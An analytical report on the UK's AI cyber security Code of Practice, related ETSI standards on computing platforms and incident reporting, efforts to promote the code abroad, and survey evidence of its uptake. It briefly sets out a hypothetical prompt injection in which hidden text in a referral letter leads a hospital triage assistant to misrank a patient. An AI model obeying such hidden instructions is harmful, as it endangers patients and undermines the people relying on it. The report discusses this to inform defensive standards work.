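In January 2026, Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* described TR 104 159 as further guidance that would follow the baseline standard. The published report, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), has a quite different subject from the standard. It covers misinformation, deepfakes, spam, copyright and loss of confidentiality, and much of its advice is for online platforms that have to find and remove harmful content.

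The report is most useful on the limits of common remedies. Developers can label synthetic content with metadata or watermarks, but people who build sexual deepfake tools are unlikely to do so. Other people can remove the labels, and ordinary editing can damage them. If labels became common, viewers might also distrust genuine recordings without one, and somebody caught on video could dismiss the footage as fake.

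ETSI also acknowledges that red teaming, which DSIT removed from the Code, has limits. Tests in a controlled setting do not fully reproduce real use, and results are hard to compare across models because testers adapt their attacks to each one. However, ETSI offers only general advice on indirect prompt injection, which is to keep data clean, evaluate systems before deployment, train users and add technical guardrails. The software firm behind the hospital's triage assistant would learn more about this from the NCSC.

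### What a computing platform has to protect

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), or TS 104 033, is for designers of the platforms that AI systems run on, mainly in data centres and at "edge" sites closer to users. A hospital that restricts what its triage assistant does still depends on the servers running it. If the hospital rents those servers, another customer may be using the same chips, and the cloud company's administrators may control the operating system.

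In December 2023 ETSI expected this to be the committee's first technical specification, but ETSI did not publish it until May 2026. ETSI adopted the threat analysis from the ISG's February 2023 report without change.

The specification divides a platform into three layers: hardware, basic software such as the operating system, and the tools that AI applications use directly. In the main duties listed below, an "accelerator" is a chip, such as a graphics processor, that does the heavy calculation for AI, and a "tenant" is one of several customers who share the platform.

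| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Reserve each tenant's share of an accelerator for that tenant, enforce quotas, separate network traffic to remote accelerators | Isolate tenants in hardware, keep prompts, data and reasoning apart |
| Confidentiality | Protect models and datasets in storage and in transit | Let tenants manage their own keys, tie decryption to a particular accelerator, protect the link between processor and accelerator |
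| Start-up and integrity | Use secure boot | Verify a model before running it |
| Access | Disable external physical interfaces such as debug ports after manufacture, ban remote access with full ("root") privileges | Monitor privileged accounts for anomalies |
| Logs | Record events that concern AI assets, restrict access to the records | Prevent changes to the records |
| Training | Detect faults and attacks, then resume the training run | None |
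| Attacks on running models | None | Detect model stealing, adversarial inputs and queries designed to waste energy or time |

#### Isolation and encryption

The isolation rules would stop another tenant from using the memory reserved for the hospital's assistant or taking over the assistant's share of the chip. ETSI prefers hardware isolation, in which each tenant has its own part of the chip instead of taking turns using the whole chip.

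Tying decryption to a particular accelerator helps a different party. If the software firm installed the assistant on a small server inside a clinic, a thief who copied the encrypted model file could not run it elsewhere, because only the designated accelerator could decrypt it.

ETSI also recommends isolating prompts, data and reasoning to prevent injection attacks. This gives only partial protection, because separate hardware channels can stop one program from altering another's prompt but do not prevent a language model from following an instruction hidden in a letter it has to read.

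#### Attestation

In secure boot, a small piece of trusted code checks the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after, and so on. Attestation lets another party verify the result. The hardware records measurements, in effect fingerprints of the software it has loaded, and reports them to that party, which compares them with the expected values.

ETSI combines attestation with encryption in a procedure for "confidential computing", which protects data while the platform is processing it:

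1. An administrator asks for a protected environment.
2. A secure area on the main processor's side measures and sets up its own half.
3. It asks the accelerator to do the same and send back its measurement.
4. It verifies that measurement.
5. If the security policy calls for encryption, the two sides agree on a key.

The assistant could then process referral letters without exposing them even to the platform's root administrator. But this procedure is in an annex that ETSI labels informative, and it uses "should" throughout. The main text mentions remote attestation only in an example of how to meet the secure boot requirement. A platform could therefore comply with TS 104 033 without giving the hospital proof of what software it was running. A hospital that wants such proof should require it in the contract.

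#### A bill of materials for models

ETSI recommends that platforms offer a "model bill of materials" service to cover the models and datasets that a software bill of materials leaves out. During training, a developer would submit details such as the datasets, any pre-trained model and the test results. The platform would calculate a hash or digital signature for the record and return a proof that others could check.

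Like a matching hash, the proof shows that nobody has altered the record since the platform processed it, but the record may have been false to begin with. Publishing the whole list would help attackers plan, so ETSI suggests dividing it into public and private items. The format of the proof still needs to be standardised.

#### An incomplete match with the baseline

In its announcement, carried by SecurityWorldMarket as *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026), ETSI presents the specification as aligned with EN 304 223 and as helping with compliance with the AI Act. An annex matches the specification's clauses to the baseline's provisions, but leaves out the provision on confidential model weights (5.4.2 in the Code). This is odd, because encryption, isolation and hardware-bound keys are what a laboratory would use to protect weights.

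The annex also treats the platform as a System Operator. This does not settle the position of a cloud company that only rents out servers, which fits none of the Code's roles clearly. A platform is equipment rather than an organisation, and the annex cannot change the definition in EN 304 223.

### A common format for AI incidents

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, but each uses its own format and there is no common way to find them all. To address this, ETSI published the AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) in two parts in March 2026.

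#### The directory

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) specifies a directory of places to find incident information. Each entry must give the format version, the resource's type, name and address, and a contact. Notes on access and other details are optional. An entry can point to another directory, so anyone can copy and extend the lists without a central authority. ETSI took this design from the Global CVE system for software vulnerabilities, which Luxembourg's computer incident response centre supports.

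ETSI expects three groups to use AICIE: independent collectors of incidents, governments that run their own repositories, and companies that deal with flaws in their AI products. A collector may want to count injuries across countries, while a company needs enough technical detail to reproduce a failure.

Under ETSI's definition, an "incident" must lead to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. An event that could plausibly lead to harm is a "hazard". If a hidden instruction pushed a patient down the hospital's queue and the delay made them sicker, that would be an incident. The same attack would be a hazard if a nurse noticed the false ranking in time.

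#### The incident record

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines an incident record with 30 fields, eight of them compulsory. ETSI based the fields on the 29 criteria in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* and added a version number. The hospital might complete a record like this.

| Subject | Compulsory fields | Optional fields | Example |
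|---|---|---|---|
| The event | Format version, title, description, supporting material | Date, countries | "Hidden text in a letter changed the queue", with a link to the hospital's report |
| People and organisations | Submitter | Developer, parties affected | The hospital, as a user of the system |
| Part played by AI | Relationship to the incident | Product and version, task, level of autonomy, involvement of several systems | Contributing factor, with a person in the loop |
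| Harm | Severity, type | Consequences, human rights, AI principles, critical infrastructure | Incident, physical, injury, healthcare |
| Setting | None | Industry, business function, breadth of deployment, usage rights | One hospital |
| Technical causes | None | Links to the training data or model, wrongful use, steps to reproduce | The text of the letter and the number of attempts |
| Follow-up | None | Action taken, other information | Mitigation: the assistant no longer reads attachments |

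A valid record does not have to name the AI product or give the date. That makes reporting easier for a patient who knows neither, but other hospitals could not tell from such a record whether they used the same system. Records also have no dedicated field for the method of attack, so a search for prompt injection would depend on each submitter's wording. ETSI plans a third part, a "security container", which could supply this detail.

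The directory part defines a unique identifier for each incident, but the record has no field for that identifier. If the hospital, the software firm and a journalist all reported the same case, a researcher might count three incidents.

The format also needs correcting before programmers can rely on it. The machine-readable version contains unfinished web addresses and lacks several commas, so standard software would reject it as printed. The severity list includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster", which the OECD includes. The list of tasks omits content generation, although a submitter can add it as free text.

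#### Who has to report

AICIE supplies a format, but using it is voluntary. ETSI links it to Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Providers must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

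ETSI also cites the baseline requirements as a source of duties to share information. It refers to five provisions but lists four, on audit trails, incident plans, support for users and logging. None of the four requires an organisation to report an incident to an authority or a public database, so a company could keep excellent records under EN 304 223 without sending them to anyone.

ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard now in working draft, may become a competing format. According to NIST, the draft also builds on the OECD framework. This shared origin should make it easier to convert records between the two formats.

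### Where the documents connect with the baseline

| Duty in the Code | What it leaves open | ETSI documents that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand attacks (2.2) | Which defences to use | TR 104 222, TS 104 033 |
| Analyse threats (3.1) | How to identify and describe them | TR 104 221, TS 104 050 |
| Make outputs easy to assess (principle 4) | What an explanation should contain | TS 104 224 |
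| Protect sensitive data and weights (5.4) | How to isolate and encrypt them | TS 104 033 |
| Prepare for incidents and keep logs (6.5 and 12.1) | How to describe an incident to outsiders | AICIE |

EN 304 223 has no normative references, so an organisation can comply with it without using any of these documents. Nor does TS 104 033 require platforms to support the baseline; it says only that they "should". The only document it treats as necessary is TS 104 224.

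This means a small developer doesn't have to read hundreds of pages, but it leaves "proportionate" protection as open to interpretation as before. A buyer that wants a model encrypted and tied to a particular chip can name TS 104 033 in its contract and list which recommendations are compulsory.

### Current work and AI agents

Besides the third part of AICIE, Cadzow's 2025 list included two proposals. One would turn a report on privacy into a specification, with rules to ensure that nobody can recover data removed from an AI system. This would help fill the Code's gap on deleting one person's data. The other was a report on functional safety, meaning how developers keep a product from causing harm when it operates or fails.

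ETSI has published little on AI agents. Its report on generative AI mentions them only in one note, which says the same principles of trustworthiness can apply. The programme for ETSI's October security conference (ETSI, 2026) listed a talk by Cadzow on EN 304 223 as the baseline for agentic AI, but it is unclear whether TC SAI has started its own specification on the subject.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, lists TC SAI as a liaison for two current projects on AI agents. *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* is a technical report due in December 2027. *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents* is due in the last quarter of 2028 and is meant to become a formal recommendation. Most of the organisations supporting the two projects are Chinese telecoms and technology companies.

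## How the UK promotes the code abroad

From the start, the UK government wanted other countries to use its baseline for AI security. It planned to write a national code, have an international body turn the code into a standard, and then persuade foreign governments and buyers to refer to the standard in their own rules and contracts. The first two steps were complete by December 2025, but the third depends on those governments and buyers, which the UK does not control.

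In *The UK Government's Approach to the Cyber Security of AI*, Deacon (2024), who led DSIT's work on AI standards, told an ETSI conference that standards were an effective way to spread good practice. He also saw international interest in an aligned approach, though he named no interested country in his slides.

### What the UK hopes to gain

A shared standard would give British firms one set of requirements to meet. If the software firm behind the triage assistant sold it to hospitals in Leeds, Dublin and Singapore, and all three asked for evidence under EN 304 223, the firm could give each the same threat model and test reports. The UK government's *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards, boosting growth and protecting consumers* made this argument for connected devices in October 2025, promising lower costs and fewer repeat tests. But the saving depends on buyers accepting the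 same evidence, and two hospitals could both cite the standard and still insist on separate tests.

The UK also wants to influence rules made elsewhere. It has no vote on EU law, but a foreign legislator who cited EN 304 223 would be using requirements that British officials largely wrote. Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, claimed in the UK government's press release *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy* that the UK was "setting global benchmarks for secure innovation", but the release named no foreign government that planned to use the Code.

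Finally, British organisations buy much of their AI from abroad. In DSIT's 2024 survey, businesses named ChatGPT, made by an American company, more often than any other product. A voluntary British code has little influence on a developer in California, but if customers in several large markets asked for the same protections, the developer would have a commercial reason to provide them. British users would then benefit even if the developer did not know about the Code.

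### Why DSIT chose ETSI

DSIT gave three reasons for taking the Code to ETSI: industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast.

EN 304 223 is free to download, whereas the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) charges for most of its standards. Free access matters most to small developers, who can read the standard before deciding whether to follow it.

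DSIT was right that ETSI would be quick. ETSI took just over ten months to turn the Code into a European Standard, while an ISO standard usually takes about three years. But ETSI was fast partly because it kept nearly all of DSIT's wording, so other countries' experts had little effect on the provisions. That gives their governments less reason to use the standard than if they had helped to write it.

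Companies can join ETSI directly, whereas in ISO they work through national standards bodies. Direct membership gives AI developers a say in requirements they will have to meet, but it favours firms that can spare staff for committee work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* describes a workshop on the Code at which participants said they were tired of consultations and overwhelmed by the number of simultaneous standards projects. They also wanted the Code to fit with international work, including NIST's risk framework.

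Familiarity with ETSI probably influenced the choice too. DSIT's predecessor had taken the device code to ETSI, and DSIT says the UK led an earlier ETSI report on the security of AI data supply chains. Deacon was already discussing a possible role for ETSI's AI committee three months before the 2024 consultation opened.

In 2024, 80% of respondents to DSIT's consultation backed its two-part plan. DSIT did not ask about ETSI separately, so they were not choosing ETSI over ISO. DSIT also asked whether the government should engage with other initiatives or forums. Of the 96 who answered, 54% said it should, and other standards bodies were among the most common suggestions. DSIT promised to monitor work at ISO, the ITU and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC.

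#### The case for ISO

ISO has national members from more than 160 countries. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, so a government in Asia or South America could defend a rule based on an ISO standard more easily than one based on a document labelled "European".

That label does not rule out adoption elsewhere, since Australia used an ETSI standard for its compulsory rules on smart devices. ETSI was a reasonable choice for a government that wanted a usable text quickly. ISO would have been slower, but its members could have done more to shape the text before being asked to adopt it.

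### The main rivals

In 2024 DSIT listed nine standards organisations with working groups on AI but argued that their work paid little attention to baseline security. That argument is weaker now because several organisations have published or drafted documents on the subject.

| Document | What it offers | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems and on their failures | Draft, 2025 |
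| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Priorities for securing AI, using it for defence and resisting attacks that use it | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| NIST's control overlays | Existing security controls, selected and adapted for particular uses of AI | In development, with a concept paper in August 2025 |
| Singapore's guidelines | Advice for system owners at five stages of a system's life | Published, October 2024 |

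It is unclear how far the ISO and NIST drafts have progressed since.

ISO/IEC 27090 covers many of the same topics as EN 304 223 but only gives guidance, so a buyer who wants requirements to put in a contract may find the ETSI text more useful. NIST's overlays are a stronger competitor in the United States because they adapt a catalogue of controls that federal agencies must already use. An agency could add the AI controls to its existing procedures. An American supplier would then have little reason to reorganise the same work under ETSI's 13 principles unless foreign customers asked for it.

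The EU has its own programme. EN 304 223 is not the standard meant to support the AI Act, and the European Commission presented a separate action plan on cyber security and AI in July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). The European Commission's *Factsheet* describes a response to the risks and opportunities that advanced AI models create for cyber security, which is a wider subject than protecting AI systems.

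ETSI responds to rival documents by showing how its requirements relate to theirs. *A world first* (2026), published by ETSI, reports that ETSI has mapped EN 304 223 to NIST's profile and Singapore's guidelines. The triage firm could use a mapping to reuse evidence from an American customer for a European one, though it would still have to check each requirement. A mapping may also make EN 304 223 seem less necessary to a buyer who already uses NIST's documents.

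### Presentations to other governments

DSIT sought foreign views before finalising the code. It received replies from Japan, Singapore and South Korea, among other places, although many came from companies and trade bodies. The NCSC counted five government responses among the 123. DSIT noted that two came from other parts of the UK government, so foreign governments may have sent only three.

Poland hosted a workshop on AI during its presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2025. In his slides for the workshop, Cadzow presented TS 104 223 as based on a British public consultation. The Polish website that published his slides also carries NCSC slides that set out a plan to support adoption "inside EU market and outside EU market". The NCSC also intended to consult other standards bodies about turning the specification into a European Standard aligned with the AI Act. The slides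 don't show whether any other government agreed to help.

In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, DSIT official Issy Hall focused more on buyers. Hall suggested that organisations refer to EN 304 223 in supplier requirements and procurement, and promised training, workshops and mappings to other documents. Buyers abroad can use the standard this way without their government's approval. A hospital group in Canada, for example, could put it in a contract, though outsiders might never know it had done so.

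By January 2026 DSIT was trying to broaden adoption and find opportunities for international collaboration, according to techUK. In May ETSI invited organisations worldwide to adopt the standard.

### Joint statements that leave the standard out

The UK has signed or issued several joint statements on technology and cyber security since ETSI adopted EN 304 223, but no joint statement or bilateral agreement is known to mention either EN 304 223 or TS 104 223 by name.

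South Korea has come closest to committing to the British baseline. In the UK government's *UK-Republic of Korea Digital Partnership Forum* (2025), issued eight days after ETSI adopted the standard, the two countries agreed to explore more collaboration, "particularly the cybersecurity of AI". This could lead to work on a common baseline, but it does not commit South Korea to the British one.

Japan and the UK have made broader promises in two partnerships, neither of which is legally binding. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-UK Strategic Cyber Partnership* (2026), they agreed to promote "regulatory and standards alignment" as part of their work on resilience. DSIT and NCSC officials then joined talks in Tokyo in February. The ministry's official summary, *The 9th Japan-UK Cyber Dialogue* (2026), covers deterrence, cooperation at the UN and help for other countries' cyber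 defences, but not AI standards. In June the two prime ministers signed the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, promising to coordinate on international standards and regulation for critical technologies.

The UK and the EU also held a cyber dialogue in December 2025. The agenda reported by the UK government (2025) included cyber legislation, deterrence and incident response, but had no item on securing AI. Officials may have discussed the standard privately at any of these meetings, but a company deciding whether to invest in compliance needs a public commitment.

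Much of Britain's recent diplomacy on AI security concerns testing advanced models rather than promoting the code. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* announces an agreement under which the two countries' AI institutes will share research and develop best practice for testing and evaluation. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reports a similar plan for research, testing and international standards for increasingly powerful systems. This work could eventually help assessors judge whether a system withstands attack, but it is separate from persuading Germany or Australia to adopt the code's 13 principles.

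Other cyber security measures received firmer support at Singapore International Cyber Week in October 2025. Nine countries, including the UK, launched a joint initiative on security labels for devices. Australia also published a voluntary code for app stores and developers that closely follows the UK's, according to the UK government. Australia's decision suggests a more direct way to spread the AI Code, since another government could copy it without waiting for a standards body. The press release on these announcements did not mention AI security, although TS 104 223 had been available for six months.

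### The name "Global Standard for AI Cyber Security"

In November 2025, DSIT's *Research on mapping the AI and software cyber security services market* called the ETSI document the "Global Standard for AI Cyber Security", a more ambitious name than ETSI's own, and credited DSIT with developing it. At the time, ETSI had published only a technical specification, and national standards organisations were still voting on the European Standard.

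It is fair to call the standard "global" because anyone in the world can use it, but the word could mislead readers into thinking that governments around the world have agreed to its requirements. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the NCSC's 2023 guidelines, but those guidelines were suggestions, and DSIT wrote the 72 provisions later.

The name also causes practical problems. A supplier in Brazil whose contract required compliance with the "Global Standard for AI Cyber Security" would not find that title in ETSI's catalogue, so the contract should cite EN 304 223 and its version number. Giving DSIT the credit may also weaken the case for adoption abroad, because one reason to take a national code to ETSI is to let other governments adopt it without appearing to follow British policy.

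### Who relies on the standard outside the UK?

Few foreign bodies are known to have published or cited the standard, and none of the known cases is a government decision to rely on it.

| Place or type of user | What has happened | Decision to rely on the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | National edition valid from 31 December 2025 | No, ETSI membership requires publication |
| Slovenia | National edition published on 6 January 2026 | No, for the same reason |
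| Serbia | National edition published on 31 March 2026 | No known decision |
| Foreign governments and regulators | No known rule or official guidance that cites it | None known |
| Public procurement rules | No known example | None known |
| Labelling schemes | No known example | None known |

The deadline for national editions passed in September 2026, so there are probably many more of them. ETSI says that standards bodies from over 30 European countries took part in the approval process. Saying that each of these countries has "adopted" the standard would be technically correct but misleading, because an Estonian edition, for example, does not mean that any Estonian ministry relies on it.

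Examples may exist even though none are known. A city council's tender or a regulator's guidance in another language could cite the standard without being noticed abroad. A national law or a large labelling scheme that cited it would be harder to miss, and ETSI and the UK government would both have good reason to publicise it.

Australia is a plausible candidate to use EN 304 223. *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026), published by the Australian trade publication IDM, notes that three Australian government bodies are ETSI members, including the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. IDM considers the standard consistent with Australia's approach to AI governance but reports no decision to use it.

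Singapore has less need of the standard because its Cyber Security Agency published its own *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* six months before ETSI finished TS 104 223. A mapping between the two might help companies use both, but because ETSI produced it, it doesn't show that Singapore accepts compliance with one as compliance with the other.

Researchers have begun to cite the standard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists both EN 304 223 and prEN 18282, the draft meant to support the AI Act, in its references. Such citations help lawyers and engineers find the standard but give companies no reason to comply with it.

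### Why adoption has been slow

There is no known AI equivalent of Finland's label for connected devices, nearly 20 months after ETSI published TS 104 223. EN 304 223 is only a year old, and governments take time to change their rules, but Finland launched its label nine months after ETSI's first specification for connected devices, using a draft of the later European Standard.

The lack of an established assessment method probably explains part of the difference, because a labelling agency has to decide which products pass. Finland labelled devices without a finished ETSI test specification, but devices are much easier to check than AI systems. A government could still require suppliers to explain how they meet each provision, without awarding a label.

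Competition from American, EU and Singaporean documents is likely to be a more lasting obstacle. The UK's best prospects may be countries that have no AI security baseline and do not want to write one. A free 16-page standard with a detailed guide would save them a lot of work.

Someone in the British government also has to keep promoting the code abroad, and it has been unclear who will since the decision to break up DSIT. The NCSC can explain the standard to its foreign counterparts, but it says it is not a policy department or a regulator. A ministry would normally have to negotiate any agreement for another country to accept British evidence of compliance.

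## Whether the code has changed what developers do

The government has not shown that the Code has changed developers' practice. Since January 2025 it has published several studies that touch on AI security, but their respondents were mainly companies that sell security services or businesses that use AI. No study set out to survey the developers who build and adapt AI systems.

### Five studies and what they measure

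DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) counted firms active in the UK that sell protection for AI systems. Its researchers repeated the count for DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). The UK government also commissioned a survey of such firms and published the results in July 2026. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) asked businesses in general new questions about AI, and DSIT's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* covered cyber security firms' use of AI.

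| Study | Source of the data | Date | Main figure on AI | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market analysis | Company websites and records | Published March 2025 | 66 firms sell AI security | Services on sale |
| Sectoral analysis | The same kinds of source | Published 2026 | 111 firms sell AI security | Services on sale |
| Provider survey | 50 firms that sell AI security | November 2025 to January 2026 | 92% had heard of the Code | Awareness, and what sellers say they do |
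| Breaches survey | 2,112 businesses | August to December 2025 | 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI had security practices for it | What mostly users of AI say they do |
| Skills survey | Cyber security firms | July to November 2024 | 53% had staff using AI | Use of AI as a tool |

None of these figures measures how well an AI system withstands attack. The skills survey can't show any effect of the Code, because its fieldwork ended two months before DSIT published the Code.

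The number of firms selling AI security grew by 68% in about a year, and the number of specialists among them rose from 14 to 32. One firm with fewer than ten staff told DSIT's researchers that it had gone from one AI job the year before to 14 or 15. Demand is clearly rising, but more businesses were also adopting AI, which would bring in work even without the Code.

The count is also approximate. The researchers classified firms mainly from the text of their websites, partly with a language model, so an established security company could join the list by adding a page about AI. DSIT warned that some firms may overstate what they can do.

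### What the sellers said

The provider survey contains the best evidence that anyone uses the Code. Pye Tait Consulting, the research company that ran it, asked firms which guidance they refer to when creating or selling AI security services. Half named the Code and 48% named the ETSI standard before the interviewer had mentioned either. Only NCSC guidance (58%) and the firms' own internal processes (54%) were named more often.

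Half of the 50 respondents is only 25 firms. These firms also earn money when customers worry about AI security, so they could be expected to know of the government's main document on the subject. The answers were also less spontaneous than they look. Six days before the fieldwork began, DSIT published a notice saying that the research concerned the "Global Standard for AI Cyber Security", so anyone who read it before the interview knew what DSIT was interested in.

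The 86% figure for awareness of the standard is odd, because Pye Tait started interviewing on 26 November 2025, before ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December and announced it on 14 January 2026. Many respondents must have been thinking of the earlier technical specification, or said they knew the standard because its name sounded familiar.

Far fewer firms said they refer to the documents when dealing with clients (16% for the Code and 14% for the standard). Developers who buy security services may therefore get help that follows the Code without learning that it exists. That would still be a success for DSIT, but a survey of developers' awareness would miss it.

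Pye Tait asked the firms that knew of the documents how much they expected the documents to influence their tools and services, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.1 and the most common answer was 5. Many firms that gave high scores already followed similar standards. The UK government's report concludes that for these firms the codes act "less as a catalyst for change and more as a validation of existing approaches", a point that critics of voluntary codes also make.

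The survey is more informative about the help a developer can buy. Of the firms that answered, 78% had a service mainly intended to help customers evaluate threats and manage risks, but 27% offered nothing on disposing of data and models. Clients paid nothing for 35% of the services and £50,000 a year or more for 37%. The researchers conclude that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That is true of the free services, but a company with five employees is unlikely to spend £50,000 on meeting a voluntary code.

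### What businesses that use AI said

The breaches survey has a much better sample. Ipsos chose businesses at random and weighted the answers to represent UK businesses with employees. It found that 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were doing so and 6% were actively considering it. Of the businesses in these three groups, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI, which is about 7% of all businesses. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

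In DSIT's 2024 survey, 40% of businesses already using AI said they had such practices. That survey was unweighted and over-represented larger firms, while the newer figure of 24% includes businesses that are only considering AI and have little to protect yet. The lower figure therefore does not show that security got worse. DSIT will have a usable trend only when it asks the new question again.

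The question was also broad. A rule against pasting customers' details into a chatbot would probably count as a practice, and a company could have introduced such a rule for reasons unrelated to the Code.

DSIT could have found out how many businesses know about the Code, but the list of government initiatives that Ipsos read out to them included the software and governance codes and left out the AI Code. The answers might have been unreliable anyway, because some people probably say yes to any title that sounds plausible. In the survey, 22% of businesses said they had heard of the Software Security Code of Practice, which was at most seven months old, compared with 17% for Cyber Essentials, which began in 2014.

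Even among businesses that recalled at least one of the government's initiatives, 46% had done nothing as a result, while 38% had changed something.

### What might persuade a developer

#### Customers and public contracts

Developers have a good reason to follow the Code if customers refuse to buy from those that do not. The share of large businesses that required suppliers to hold some kind of security certificate or accreditation rose from 21% to 41% in a year, and the share that specifically required Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26%. The sample contained only 155 large businesses, but DSIT found both increases statistically significant.

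However, these buyers were asking for certificates, and there is no known certification scheme for the Code or the standard. Most other buyers ask for very little security. Only 22% of all businesses considered cyber security to a large extent when they bought software. One medium-sized wholesaler or retailer bought a new customer database despite objecting that it did not support multi-factor authentication, which requires users to give a second proof of identity.

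Public contracts can be more effective. One security firm told DSIT's researchers that law firms had needed Cyber Essentials certification to get legal aid funding, and that it had run a sales campaign around the deadline. Another said that about 90% of its customers came because a contract required security measures, and "almost never because they want to improve cyber security". The researchers spoke to only a little over 20 people. Both firms sell security services, but neither had an obvious reason to understate its customers' interest in security.

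It is unclear whether any British public body or regulator requires suppliers to follow the AI Code. Individual firms in the provider survey suggested adding it to procurement requirements to increase uptake, so this was probably not common practice in January 2026.

#### Insurers

Insurers could offer cheaper cover to companies that follow the Code. In the UK, 47% of businesses have some insurance against cyber risks, although only 10% have a dedicated policy. A charity told Ipsos that cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials, so insurers already influence security through their prices.

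It would be harder with the Code. An insurer can ask for a Cyber Essentials certificate and check five controls, but the Code has 72 provisions and no certificate. Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate how much the Code reduces losses. Sellers of AI security also said that insurers' demands might help in future.

#### Reputation

In July 2026 the government launched a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. According to SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026), it had 60 signatories, including Microsoft and Vodafone. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, but the list of signatories is public, and journalists quickly noticed that Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover had not signed. They also noticed that the outsourcing company Capita had signed after large data breaches and a substantial fine. A signature is therefore weak evidence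 of good security, although customers can quote the pledge to a company that signed it.

Companies cannot sign up to the AI Code, so developers get little public credit for following it and face little embarrassment if they don't. The pledge could have included a commitment to follow the Code, but its three main commitments concern boards, an NCSC warning service and Cyber Essentials.

It is also unclear whether any frontier laboratory has publicly committed to the Code or to EN 304 223. Even a laboratory that meets most of the provisions may have adopted its practices without any influence from DSIT. In April 2023, for example, OpenAI began paying outsiders to report security flaws, before the NCSC had published the guidelines on which the Code is based.

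#### The prospect of a law

Companies may adopt a voluntary code early if they expect its contents to become compulsory. Some device makers probably did so before the 2024 rules took effect. An investor told DSIT's researchers that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was causing operators of critical infrastructure to spend more even before Parliament had passed it.

Among sellers of AI security, 51% said legislation would encourage them to offer more services, but about 70% said a substantial increase in demand from clients would. A law would presumably create some of that demand. The threat of legislation is weaker for AI developers because ministers have not said they intend to make the Code compulsory.

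### Two other voluntary schemes

The government published a voluntary code for app stores and app developers in December 2022. It has an advantage over the AI Code because store operators are supposed to check that apps meet a security and privacy baseline, and an app that a major store rejects loses most of its potential users. A few companies run the largest stores, so officials can also ask each of them what it has done.

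The AI Code has no gatekeeper of this kind. Hugging Face hosts models from a huge number of developers, but the Code probably doesn't cover it for models it only hosts, because it neither develops nor deploys them. If it refused to list models that lacked a contact for reporting flaws, many hobbyists would quickly add one. DSIT could have given model libraries a role, which would probably have influenced more small developers than workshops would.

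Cyber Essentials shows that a voluntary scheme can spread slowly even when it offers a certificate that some government contracts require. After 11 years, 5% of businesses said they held the certificate, up from 3% the year before. Among large businesses, the share was 35%. But 24% of all businesses reported having controls in all five areas the scheme covers. Most of them had evidently adopted the controls without seeking the certificate, perhaps because a customer or IT supplier had told them to, or because the controls seemed sensible.

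A measurement of the AI Code's effect that counted only the companies claiming to follow it would miss those that do the same things under another name. Counting good practices instead would include things that companies would have done without the Code.

### Binding rules in late 2026

The UK has no general law on the security of AI systems. The main cyber security legislation in progress is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. It would extend existing duties on essential services, such as energy, water and health, to more of the companies those services depend on. The main additions are data centres and managed service providers, which run IT systems for other organisations.

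*UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that ministers were considering adding a power to the Bill to ban purchases from risky vendors. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow, so companies do not yet know exactly what they will have to do.

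The Bill would affect the hospital with the triage assistant indirectly. The hospital may already have legal duties to secure the systems it relies on, and the Bill could cover some of its suppliers. The Bill would not cover the software firm just for fine-tuning a language model, but the firm might count as a managed service provider if it also ran the assistant for the hospital under contract.

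It is unclear whether the Bill or its secondary legislation will refer to the Code. The simplest approach would be to copy the device regulations, which let manufacturers comply by following the matching provisions of an ETSI standard. Ministers could likewise let operators of essential services meet part of their duties by following EN 304 223. Its provisions on logs and incident plans would suit the October amendment best.

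In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government also said it would seek a law placing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. No such Act is known, and the commitments of October 2026 went into the cyber security bill instead.

### Should the Code be compulsory?

A voluntary code has the advantage of speed. DSIT took eight and a half months to get from a public draft to the final text. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament 11 months after its introduction, and the detailed rules, to be set in secondary legislation, were still to come. Attacks continue while legislation is being prepared, and a developer that wanted advice in early 2025 could get it from the code straight away.

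A voluntary code should also be easier to revise, but the UK government has made little use of this. In July 2026, seven months after ETSI adopted the European Standard, the government was still promising to update the Code "shortly" to match it.

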